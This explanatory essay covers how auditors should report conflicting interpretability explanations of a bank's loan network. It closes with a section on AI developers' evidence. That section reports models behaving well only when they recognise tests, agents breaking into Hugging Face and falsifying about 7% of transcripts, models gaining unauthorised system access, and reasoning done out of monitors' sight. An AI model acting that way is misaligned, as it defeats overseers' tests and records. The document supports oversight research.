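$$\widehat{RID}_j(k) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\{f \in \mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f) \le k\}|}{|\mathcal{R}_b|},$$

where $\mathcal{R}_b$ is the Rashomon set for resample $b$ and $\phi_j(f)$ is the importance of the variable in model $f$. On independently simulated datasets with noise, the resulting intervals had a median overlap of 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for two methods that did not resample.

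Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV RNA in 14,614 infected cells. LINC00486, a little-studied gene, ranked first, with 78.4% of the distribution above zero. They present this as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for a good model, but they also report that the MCR range included zero in 96.2% of resamples. In nearly every resample, then, at least one good tree did not rely on the gene. Good models often use LINC00486, which makes it a promising lead, but it is not necessary for a good model.

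An auditor can resample her prompts in the same way to see whether the ends of a range depend on just a few prompts. She should not read the resulting shares as probabilities, because they count every member equally and so have the problem with duplicates described in the previous section.

### Unanimous claims, ranges and clusters

These methods describe many models of one dataset, whereas the auditor has many explanations of one network. She can measure how much the bank's network relies on the postcode as an input without a set of explanations, by changing the postcodes and counting the decisions that change. She needs the set for claims about what happens inside the network, where the explanations differ. For those claims, she can replace importance with any quantity that each explanation implies.

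Suppose five acceptable circuits put 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.71 and 0.77 of an effect in the early layers. The mean is 0.41, which describes none of them. The auditor can report three other things:

| Output | Result for the five circuits |
|---|---|
| A claim true in every member | The early layers produce at least 15% of the effect, but not all of it |
| A range | 0.15 to 0.77 |
| Clusters | Three circuits at 0.15 to 0.22, and two at 0.71 to 0.77 |

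Unanimous claims can be combined, because if every circuit implies A and every circuit implies B, then every circuit implies both. This doesn't always work for majority claims. With three circuits, A might hold in the first two and B in the last two, so only the second circuit supports both. The audit report is the place to address how large a majority an auditor should require before reporting a claim.

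Reporting a separate range for each variable can hide a claim that holds for every circuit. In the bank's case, suppose the residence circuit implies that replacing the residence activation would lower refusals by 30 points and replacing the postcode activation would change nothing, while the postcode circuits imply the reverse. The reduction then ranges from 0 to 30 points for each variable, which seems to allow for a network that uses neither. Yet every circuit implies that replacing both activations would lower refusals by 30 points.

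*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) avoids this loss of information by plotting each model as a point, with one coordinate for its reliance on each variable. The bank's circuits would appear at (30, 0) and (0, 30), with nothing in between, so the auditor would see that residence and postcode are alternatives.

As with weights, the number of circuits in a cluster is not evidence for it. Rashomon capacity, a measure that *CASHomon Sets* (2026) adapts to whole datasets, doesn't depend on these counts, so adding forty copies of one circuit leaves it unchanged. It weights the members so that their predictions for one case disagree as much as possible. For a yes-or-no decision, the capacity is 1 if all members make the same prediction and 2 if some assign probability 1 to "yes" and others assign probability 1 to "no".

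When circuits fall into clusters, the clusters sometimes correspond to different groups of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) groups prompts on which similar edges matter and finds a circuit for each group. It treats the groups as hypotheses and tests whether each circuit is faithful mainly to its own group. When it pooled prompts from two tasks, ordinary methods returned one circuit that combined both mechanisms and was about as faithful as separate circuits. Agreement among circuits found on pooled prompts can therefore be misleading, because they may all combine separate mechanisms.

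### Whether the disagreement is real

Differences between explanations can also come from the method that produced them. Spieker and colleagues tested this with SHAP and LIME, two common methods that score how much each input variable contributed to a prediction. If SHAP or LIME ranks a different variable first for each of two models, each model should be more sensitive to its own top variable than the other model is.

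SHAP named different top variables for two models in 10% of comparisons on the house-price data and 12% on a dataset of wine ratings. In 76% of the house-price disagreements and 66% of the wine disagreements, the models did not show the expected difference in sensitivity, so most of the disagreement came from SHAP rather than the models. LIME almost always named the same top variable for every model, and it is unclear whether one variable dominated or LIME made different models look alike. Agreement across models, like disagreement, can therefore be an artifact of the explanation method. An auditor should check that the agreement persists after changing the search program or the type of ablation.

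Language models can also write the explanations. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026; a different Li from the one who compared latents across seeds) describes a system with three agents. The first writes explanations of a dataset in ordinary language, the second uses them to make predictions, and the third revises the instructions based on the errors. The system merges explanations of similar quality into one. This improved predictions in three applications, including customer churn and patient survival.

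An auditor should be wary of copying the last step, because a merged text can contain a claim that appears in none of its sources, as with the mean of 0.41. Li also counts an explanation as faithful if it matches the true relationships in the data, but an audit needs one that matches how the network works, and the network may have learned different relationships.

### Searching for the extreme member

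A range computed from a sample of circuits is usually too narrow. If a search returns circuits independently from one fixed distribution, the chance that the next circuit's value falls outside the range of the first $N$ is $2/(N+1)$, which is a third after five circuits and 2% after 99. Even when the range stops widening, it covers only the circuits that search tends to find.

Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, show how large the shortfall can be in a study of the water cycle. They used a physical model in which neural networks supply the parameters. The observations fix how much water rises from the land in total, but not how much of it passes through plants. Ten versions trained from different random seeds nearly agreed on the plants' share, with a spread of 0.031. They then trained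 another ten with a penalty that pushed each version's plant transpiration away from its nearest neighbours'. The spread rose to 0.491, and all ten still fitted the test data better than the worst of the first ten.

The difficulty is pushing the versions apart without worsening their fit. A small step perpendicular to the gradient of the main loss leaves that loss almost unchanged. But Gikalo and colleagues train with AdamW, which rescales each coordinate of a step. Suppose the main gradient is (1, 1) and the penalty gradient is (1, −1), perpendicular to it. If AdamW triples the second coordinate, the penalty gradient becomes (1, −3), and following it makes the fit worse. They therefore remove the conflicting part after the rescaling, which leaves (2, −2), and also limit the size of the step.

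They describe their spread as a lower bound because each version avoids only its nearest neighbours. The evidence comes from one model and one quantity. An older method of removing the conflict reached a spread of 0.621, but its worst versions fitted no better than the worst ordinary ones, so some of the extra spread may not count.

An auditor can search for extreme circuits in much the same way. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* penalised overlap with a known circuit to find a different one. To find the largest acceptable share of an effect in the early layers, she would train a mask to minimise

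$$\text{penalty for missing the limits} - c\,\phi(m),$$

where $\phi(m)$ is the share that mask $m$ puts in the early layers and $c$ sets how hard to push. Changing the minus sign to a plus searches for the smallest share. She should then test both extremes on new prompts, because a search for extremes favours circuits that passed by luck or whose share she measured with a large error. An extreme circuit that passes proves that the range is at least that wide. Failing to find a more extreme one is only evidence that the range ends there.

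Sampling error in the scores can also wrongly exclude extreme members. Fisher and colleagues prove that a researcher can allow for this by widening the margin. If the loss is 1 when a circuit disagrees with the network and 0 otherwise, the sample margin for $n$ independent prompts should be

$$\epsilon' = \epsilon + 2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The resulting range covers the values of all circuits truly within $\epsilon$ of the reference with probability at least $1 - \delta$, provided the auditor can determine the quantity exactly, as she can with the share of a circuit's edges in the early layers. For a margin of one point and 95% confidence, she would have to keep every circuit within 9.6 points of the reference with 1,000 prompts, or within 3.7 points with 10,000. The guarantee therefore requires a tolerance much wider than the margin, and it assumes that she can search the whole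 set.

### Whether deep networks are themselves equifinal

In *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences*, Beven (2026) doubts a suggestion made to him that optimised deep-learning models solve the problem of equifinality in hydrology. He argues that because these models have so many weights, other sets of weights or other structures should fit nearly as well as the chosen model, and errors in the data would still affect which model fits best. He knew of no study that had tested this.

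There is good evidence from outside hydrology that Beven is right. The thirty recurrent networks that tracked odd and even counts all had perfect accuracy but different internal structures. Gikalo and colleagues, writing about eight months after Beven, come close to the test he wanted, because their neural networks fit the same water data about equally well but give different values for the plants' share. However, they judged the fit by comparing losses, whereas Beven would set limits that allow for errors in the data.

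Beven adds that how a model reaches its predictions matters for predicting what happens when the catchment changes. The same applies to an audited network when the developer retrains it. A claim that holds in every acceptable explanation of the bank's current network may fail for the retrained one, even if both make the same decisions on the test data.

### Ranges too wide to use

Ranges that cover the whole acceptable set can be wide. In simulations by Fisher and colleagues, intervals based on MCR were two to four times as wide as standard ones. But when they fitted linear models to moderately non-linear data, the MCR intervals still covered the true reliance often enough, while the standard ones began to miss it too often.

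A regulator can do little with the statement that the early layers produce between 15% and 77% of an effect. But the two circuits at the ends of that range disagree most, so they are the ones to test against each other next. A weaker claim, such as that the network uses either residence or postcode, may also be enough for the purpose.

Some of the width comes from variables that carry the same information, since a good model can rely on either. For this case, Fisher and colleagues suggest scrambling a variable only among people who are alike in the other variables. The bank would swap postcodes only between applicants with the same length of residence and repayment record. This would measure what the postcode adds to the other two variables, though such matches may be rare.

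### Sets that depend on the candidates

The properties shared by every member of the acceptable set depend on which candidates the researcher considered. In the COMPAS study, 3.61 was the highest possible reliance on age and criminal history for any model in the class, whether or not it fitted well, so COMPAS itself might rely on them more if it lies outside that class. Defining circuits as edges between whole components similarly excludes any explanation that depends on particular token positions.

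Adding a new kind of model can also remove old members from the set if the margin is relative to the best model. All 16 models in the house-price set were boosted trees, because they predicted much better than the other five kinds. Without boosted trees, models of those other kinds would have made up the set. Fixed limits of acceptability avoid this, because a new candidate cannot change whether an old one passes. The auditor can then add feature-based or position-specific explanations to her circuits and check which unanimous claims still hold across all of them.

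### When the truth is outside the set

Even a wide range may not contain the true value. In Li's example with simulated credit scores, where the true importance of every variable is known, five kinds of model all predicted the scores accurately. The true importance of the share of available credit in use was 25.0, but the models gave values from 22.6 to 24.0. All five still correctly ranked credit inquiries first and length of credit history second.

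Donnelly and colleagues link their distribution to the truth by explicitly assuming that models close to the true process in loss are also close to it in importance. The bank's circuits show how this assumption can fail, since they fit the network equally well but lead to opposite conclusions about postcodes.

More data may not help either. In Fisher and colleagues' simulations, both kinds of interval missed the true reliance too often when the true relationship was strongly non-linear, mostly because no good linear model had the right reliance. Larger samples generally made such errors worse, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. An auditor whose candidate explanations all omit a pathway faces the same risk if she only adds more ordinary prompts.

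## Writing the audit report

A regulator reading the audit of the bank's loan network is unlikely to rerun the searches, and an applicant who was refused a loan could not do so. The report therefore has to show them how much its main claim depends on the auditor's choices.

### What the reader has to be told

The auditor should state the claim first, specifically enough that it could be proved wrong. She should then list the alternatives she tried, the limits she set beforehand and how many explanations met those limits. She should also report where those explanations disagree and whether the disagreement changes the verdict. For example, the verdict is the same for two circuits that read the postcode through different attention heads.

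The reader also needs the audit's settings, because two reports may not be comparable without them. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about how small networks learn group operations, a generalised kind of arithmetic. A third study later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made their results incomparable. Lan and colleagues want researchers to publish their interventions, ablation settings, thresholds, datasets and code in a structured format, so that another auditor can recalculate the figures.

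### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act barely addresses any of this. Mahale quotes the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments. Annex IV requires providers of high-risk systems to describe the system's general logic in their technical documentation and to assess which technical measures would help people interpret its output. Article 86(1) gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision.

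None of these passages mentions circuits or requires the provider to report how many rival explanations it found, so the quoted wording would allow a bank to file one circuit and omit the rest. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. According to Lan and colleagues, the accompanying guidance acknowledges that the Act does not make clear how much transparency that is.

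The two provisions that Mahale quotes also have different readers, so the study turned each circuit into two statements. The statement for the person overseeing the system begins with the layers where the behaviour is located, while the one for the affected person begins with the part of the input that mattered, since an applicant has little use for layer numbers.

### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

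Psychologists faced the same freedom of choice in data analysis. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn warned in 2011 that researchers who don't disclose their choices can present almost anything as statistically significant. For example, a researcher testing whether a nap improves memory might have two reasonable rules for excluding participants and three ways to score recall, and she can choose whether to adjust for age. That makes 12 possible analyses. If her paper reports only one, readers can't tell whether the other 11 agree.

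In a multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, the researcher runs every defensible combination and reports all the results. A specification curve, from a 2020 paper by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, shows those results in a figure. The upper part plots the 12 estimates from smallest to largest, and marks beneath each show which choices produced it. If the four smallest effects all come from the same way of scoring recall, the reader can see that the conclusion depends on the scoring.

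Audit results are often statements, which have no natural order. Mahale therefore groups the specifications by the claim they lead to and puts the most common claim first. The curve becomes a staircase with one step per claim, and the width of each step is the claim's share of the specifications.

Like the weights discussed earlier, a share is not the probability that a claim is true. All the specifications use the same network, and often overlapping prompts, so they are not independent observations. Mahale therefore calculates no p-values across them and presents the confidence intervals as describing only the chosen grid.

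### A rule for filing a claim

Mahale proposes a rule that a regulator could apply to such a grid. If $N$ specifications produce a claim and $n_c$ of them produce claim $c$, the modal share is

$$\pi^* = \max_c \frac{n_c}{N}.$$

The provider may file the most common claim at tolerance $\alpha$ only if $\pi^* \ge 1 - \alpha$. With a tolerance of 0.2, at least 80% of the specifications have to agree on that claim.

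Before calculating the share, the provider has to list the settings, with a citation for each, and publish the claim map, the code that turns a circuit into a statement. The provider then reports the modal share, the flip rate and the fraction of specifications that each setting discarded. The filing also breaks down any pooled figure by circuit size, because size distorted several averages in Mahale's own study.

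The rule is attractive because a regulator doesn't have to decide which ablation or metric is correct, but somebody still has to decide which ones are defensible. An invented medical audit in Lan and colleagues' paper shows why that matters. A model labels patients' descriptions as urgent or not urgent, and researchers attribute the decision to certain components because restoring them raises the probability of "urgent". Suppose restoring one component raises that probability from 0.30 to 0.45 and the probability of "non-urgent" from 0.20 to 0.30. Both have risen by half while the probability of unrelated words has fallen, so the component has not moved the model towards either label.

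The auditors in the example recalculate the effects as the difference between the two labels' scores. They find that several components have almost no effect or a negative one, and they reject the study's main claim. A multiverse that included both metrics would have counted the misleading results alongside the sound ones. A metric that doesn't measure what the claim is about should be left out of the grid, even if many published papers use it.

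### Ten circuits and three claims

Suppose the auditor of the bank's network plans 24 specifications, from two search programs, three kinds of ablation, two sets of applicants and two circuit sizes. Fourteen of them produce no circuit that meets her limits. The other ten produce one acceptable circuit each, no two of them the same. All ten read repayment history, but they differ in what else they read:

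| Also reads | Found by the mask-learning program | Found by EAP-IG | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Postcode | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The modal share is 0.7. The chance that two circuits drawn at random support different claims is

$$F = 1 - \frac{7 \cdot 6 + 2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 0}{10 \cdot 9} \approx 0.51.$$

With a tolerance of 0.2, she can't file the claim that the network relies on repayment history and length of residence.

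She can file a coarser claim, that the network uses repayment history and some information about the applicant's home address. All ten acceptable circuits imply this, so the claim has a modal share of 1 and a flip rate of 0. But it does not settle whether the bank is breaking the law, because the law in this example forbids only the use of postcodes.

It may not satisfy a refused applicant's rights either. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rejected generic explanations of credit refusals. According to Lan and colleagues, its position is that a lender that refuses someone because of their spending behaviour has to identify the specific behaviour. "Something about your address" would probably fail such a standard, even if every circuit supported it.

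### How a bad claim could pass

The 70% partly reflects which program found more circuits. The mask-learning program found six of the seven residence circuits and no other kind, so the residence claim would have had a share of 100% if the auditor had used only that program. With only EAP-IG, its share would have been 25%, and the most common claim would have been that the network reads the postcode. She should therefore print the counts for each setting, as in the table, and recalculate the modal share with each option left out in turn.

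Mahale requires every option to come from a published implementation. This stops an analyst from inventing convenient options, but it favours methods popular enough to have software. Mahale acknowledges that the study omitted at least one defensible ablation because the software library did not include it.

A developer could also pad the grid with slight variations of the mask-learning program. If these produced five more acceptable circuits, all reading length of residence, the claim would hold in 12 of 15 circuits, exactly 80%. Merging duplicates would remove identical circuits but might miss ones that differ by a few working edges.

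Pre-registration makes any later padding of the grid visible. Mahale registered the plan, drafted an abstract for either outcome, and logged each later deviation with its date and whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result. But someone can pad a grid before registering it, so the regulator or panel that sets the limits of acceptability should also approve the grid. It should approve the tolerance as well, because at a tolerance of 0.3 the residence claim would have passed without any padding.

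Vague claims pass most easily. Every circuit in the example, for instance, also supports the statement that the network uses information from the application form. A published claim map helps if it has several nested levels of detail, as Mahale's does, and the auditor reports the share of circuits that agree at each level. The reader then sees that agreement falls from 100% on "address" to 70% on "length of residence". The auditor should also say how many different statements the map can produce, because if there are only two, the more common one always has a share of at least half. Before the search, she should write down the distinctions that the legal question depends on, because a claim that blurs one of them cannot support a verdict.

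The rule's most serious weakness is that it can leave a dangerous minority of explanations out of the report. Three of the ten circuits read the postcode, and if any of them is the correct explanation, the bank is breaking the law. At a tolerance of 0.3, the rule would still let the bank file the residence claim, which suggests that it complies. The report therefore needs a separate line for the worst acceptable case, the surviving explanation with the gravest consequences, however few circuits support it.

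The developer may object that a determined search will always turn up something alarming. That is a fair worry about circuits that merely look bad, but the postcode circuit has to meet the same limits as the others, including on new applicants. The line reporting it should also include a test that could refute it. How many explanations must agree depends on the conclusion. A statement that clears the bank should hold in every acceptable explanation, while a single acceptable postcode circuit is enough reason to order another test.

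### Standard settings and second analysts

Regulators that prescribe one setting to avoid this problem could easily prescribe the wrong one. In Mahale's study, the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts accounted for 79% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale). The metric accounted for less than 1%, yet it had the largest influence on the final claim. A standards body that looked only at how much the circuits varied would have prescribed the ablation, and nearly all of the disagreement between filings would have remained.

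A second analyst can find omissions that no statistic on the first analyst's grid would reveal. She should receive the network, the question and the limits, but not the first analyst's grid or circuits. But if both use the same software library, both will miss whatever it leaves out.

Developers have begun to use outside reviewers after serious incidents. After its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was analysing the incidents itself and planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The most useful result of such an arrangement would be a list of points on which the two analyses differ.

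### The finished paragraph

Suppose the developer ended the auditor's access before she could test the postcode directly. Her main finding might read:

> We asked whether the network uses postcodes when it refuses applicants. Under a plan filed before the search, we ran 24 specifications, and ten produced a circuit that met our limits. All ten circuits read repayment history and some information about the applicant's address. Seven of them read length of residence, two read the postcode, and one reads both. The most common claim, that the network uses length of residence alone, has a share of 70%, below the 80% we required, so we do not file it. One search program found six of those seven circuits. Under the worst of the acceptable explanations, the network refuses applicants because of their postcode, which would be unlawful, so we cannot conclude that the bank complies with the law. Our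 access ended before we could change only the postcode on 1,000 applications and count how many decisions changed. We recommend that the regulator require this test.

The auditor would put the limits, the grid, the claim map and the discarded specifications in an appendix. The counts that depend on them would go there too, because a later discovery could undermine those counts. For example, if another researcher showed that one of the three ablations damages the network, the auditor would have to recheck both the circuits she accepted and those she rejected.

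Lan and colleagues propose software to track such dependencies. Each claim would link to the experiments, assumptions and other claims that support it. If one of these failed, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. They also want a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, and gradually turn them into guidelines for auditors.

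They answer the objection that the field is too young for standards by saying that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that waiting would leave more unorganised research to sort out later. This is persuasive for reporting requirements, which take little work and don't favour any method. The platform has no users yet, so nobody knows whether researchers would maintain it. Some of its views would rank or hide claims by votes, which could again favour popular methods, though users could switch to a view that ignores the votes.

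### How AI developers report conflicting evidence

Large developers already have to report internal evidence that conflicts with a model's behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes one example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

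The two figures are compatible. The model behaved well in tests it could recognise, and the 8% estimates what it would do if it recognised them less often. That estimate depends on which direction the researchers subtract and how much of it, so a report should give the rate at several strengths, along with the rate after subtracting random directions of the same length.

Newer tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward truthful descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being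 tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present these findings as case studies and check them with independent methods. This is a sensible way to report an immature tool, but selected cases can't show how often the methods would disagree.

By November 2026, Anthropic was reporting that 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness on a scale of 1 to 10, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's belief that it is in a test to a concrete choice it made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that confusing wording and incomplete disclosure make the prevalence unclear, and that the company offers little or no estimate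 of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

An audit's reader most needs to know how a belief affects the model's behaviour, because a belief that makes the model slightly more polite matters less than one that hides misconduct. The cutoff also matters, because it counts a transcript with a score of 5 the same as one with a score of 1. Reporting the share at neighbouring cutoffs, and from a second judge, would show how much the 43% depends on the choice of cutoff and judge.

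The version of the reading tool is one of the audit's settings. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. The new version finds the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, and it filters out words the researchers consider spurious. Two auditors using different versions could therefore report different concepts for the same activation. Each should name the version used and record what the filter removed.

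Overall verdicts are usually stated in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the recent incidents. Uncertainty alone can justify changing a verdict, but readers can't check a graded verdict unless they know where each grade begins and ends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that the next model's biological risk assessment did not make clear what higher result would have crossed the threshold. A panel that sets its limits before the search avoids this problem.

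Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is easier to check because it divides its argument into numbered claims. One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment unnoticed by the company is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, and the report rates the possibility only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of them. A conclusion can be stronger than each of its supports if they are reasonably independent. However, the report's limitations include the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes, which could weaken several supports at once. Dependency tracking of the kind Lan and colleagues propose would make such a shared weakness easier to spot.

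Some investigations have no internal evidence to report. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and could not query the main model involved. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. When an auditor has no access to a model's internals, the report should say so next to the verdict, so that nobody mistakes the absence of internal evidence for a clean result.

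Demand for such evidence is growing. Anthropic's interpretability team explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which may make their written reasoning less useful for catching problems. The team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work likely to improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations into why a model misbehaved and monitors that read activations. Lindsey thinks the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy such monitors. An auditor can use a monitor's readout to decide which intervention to run next, but she should not clear a system because the readout looks harmless.
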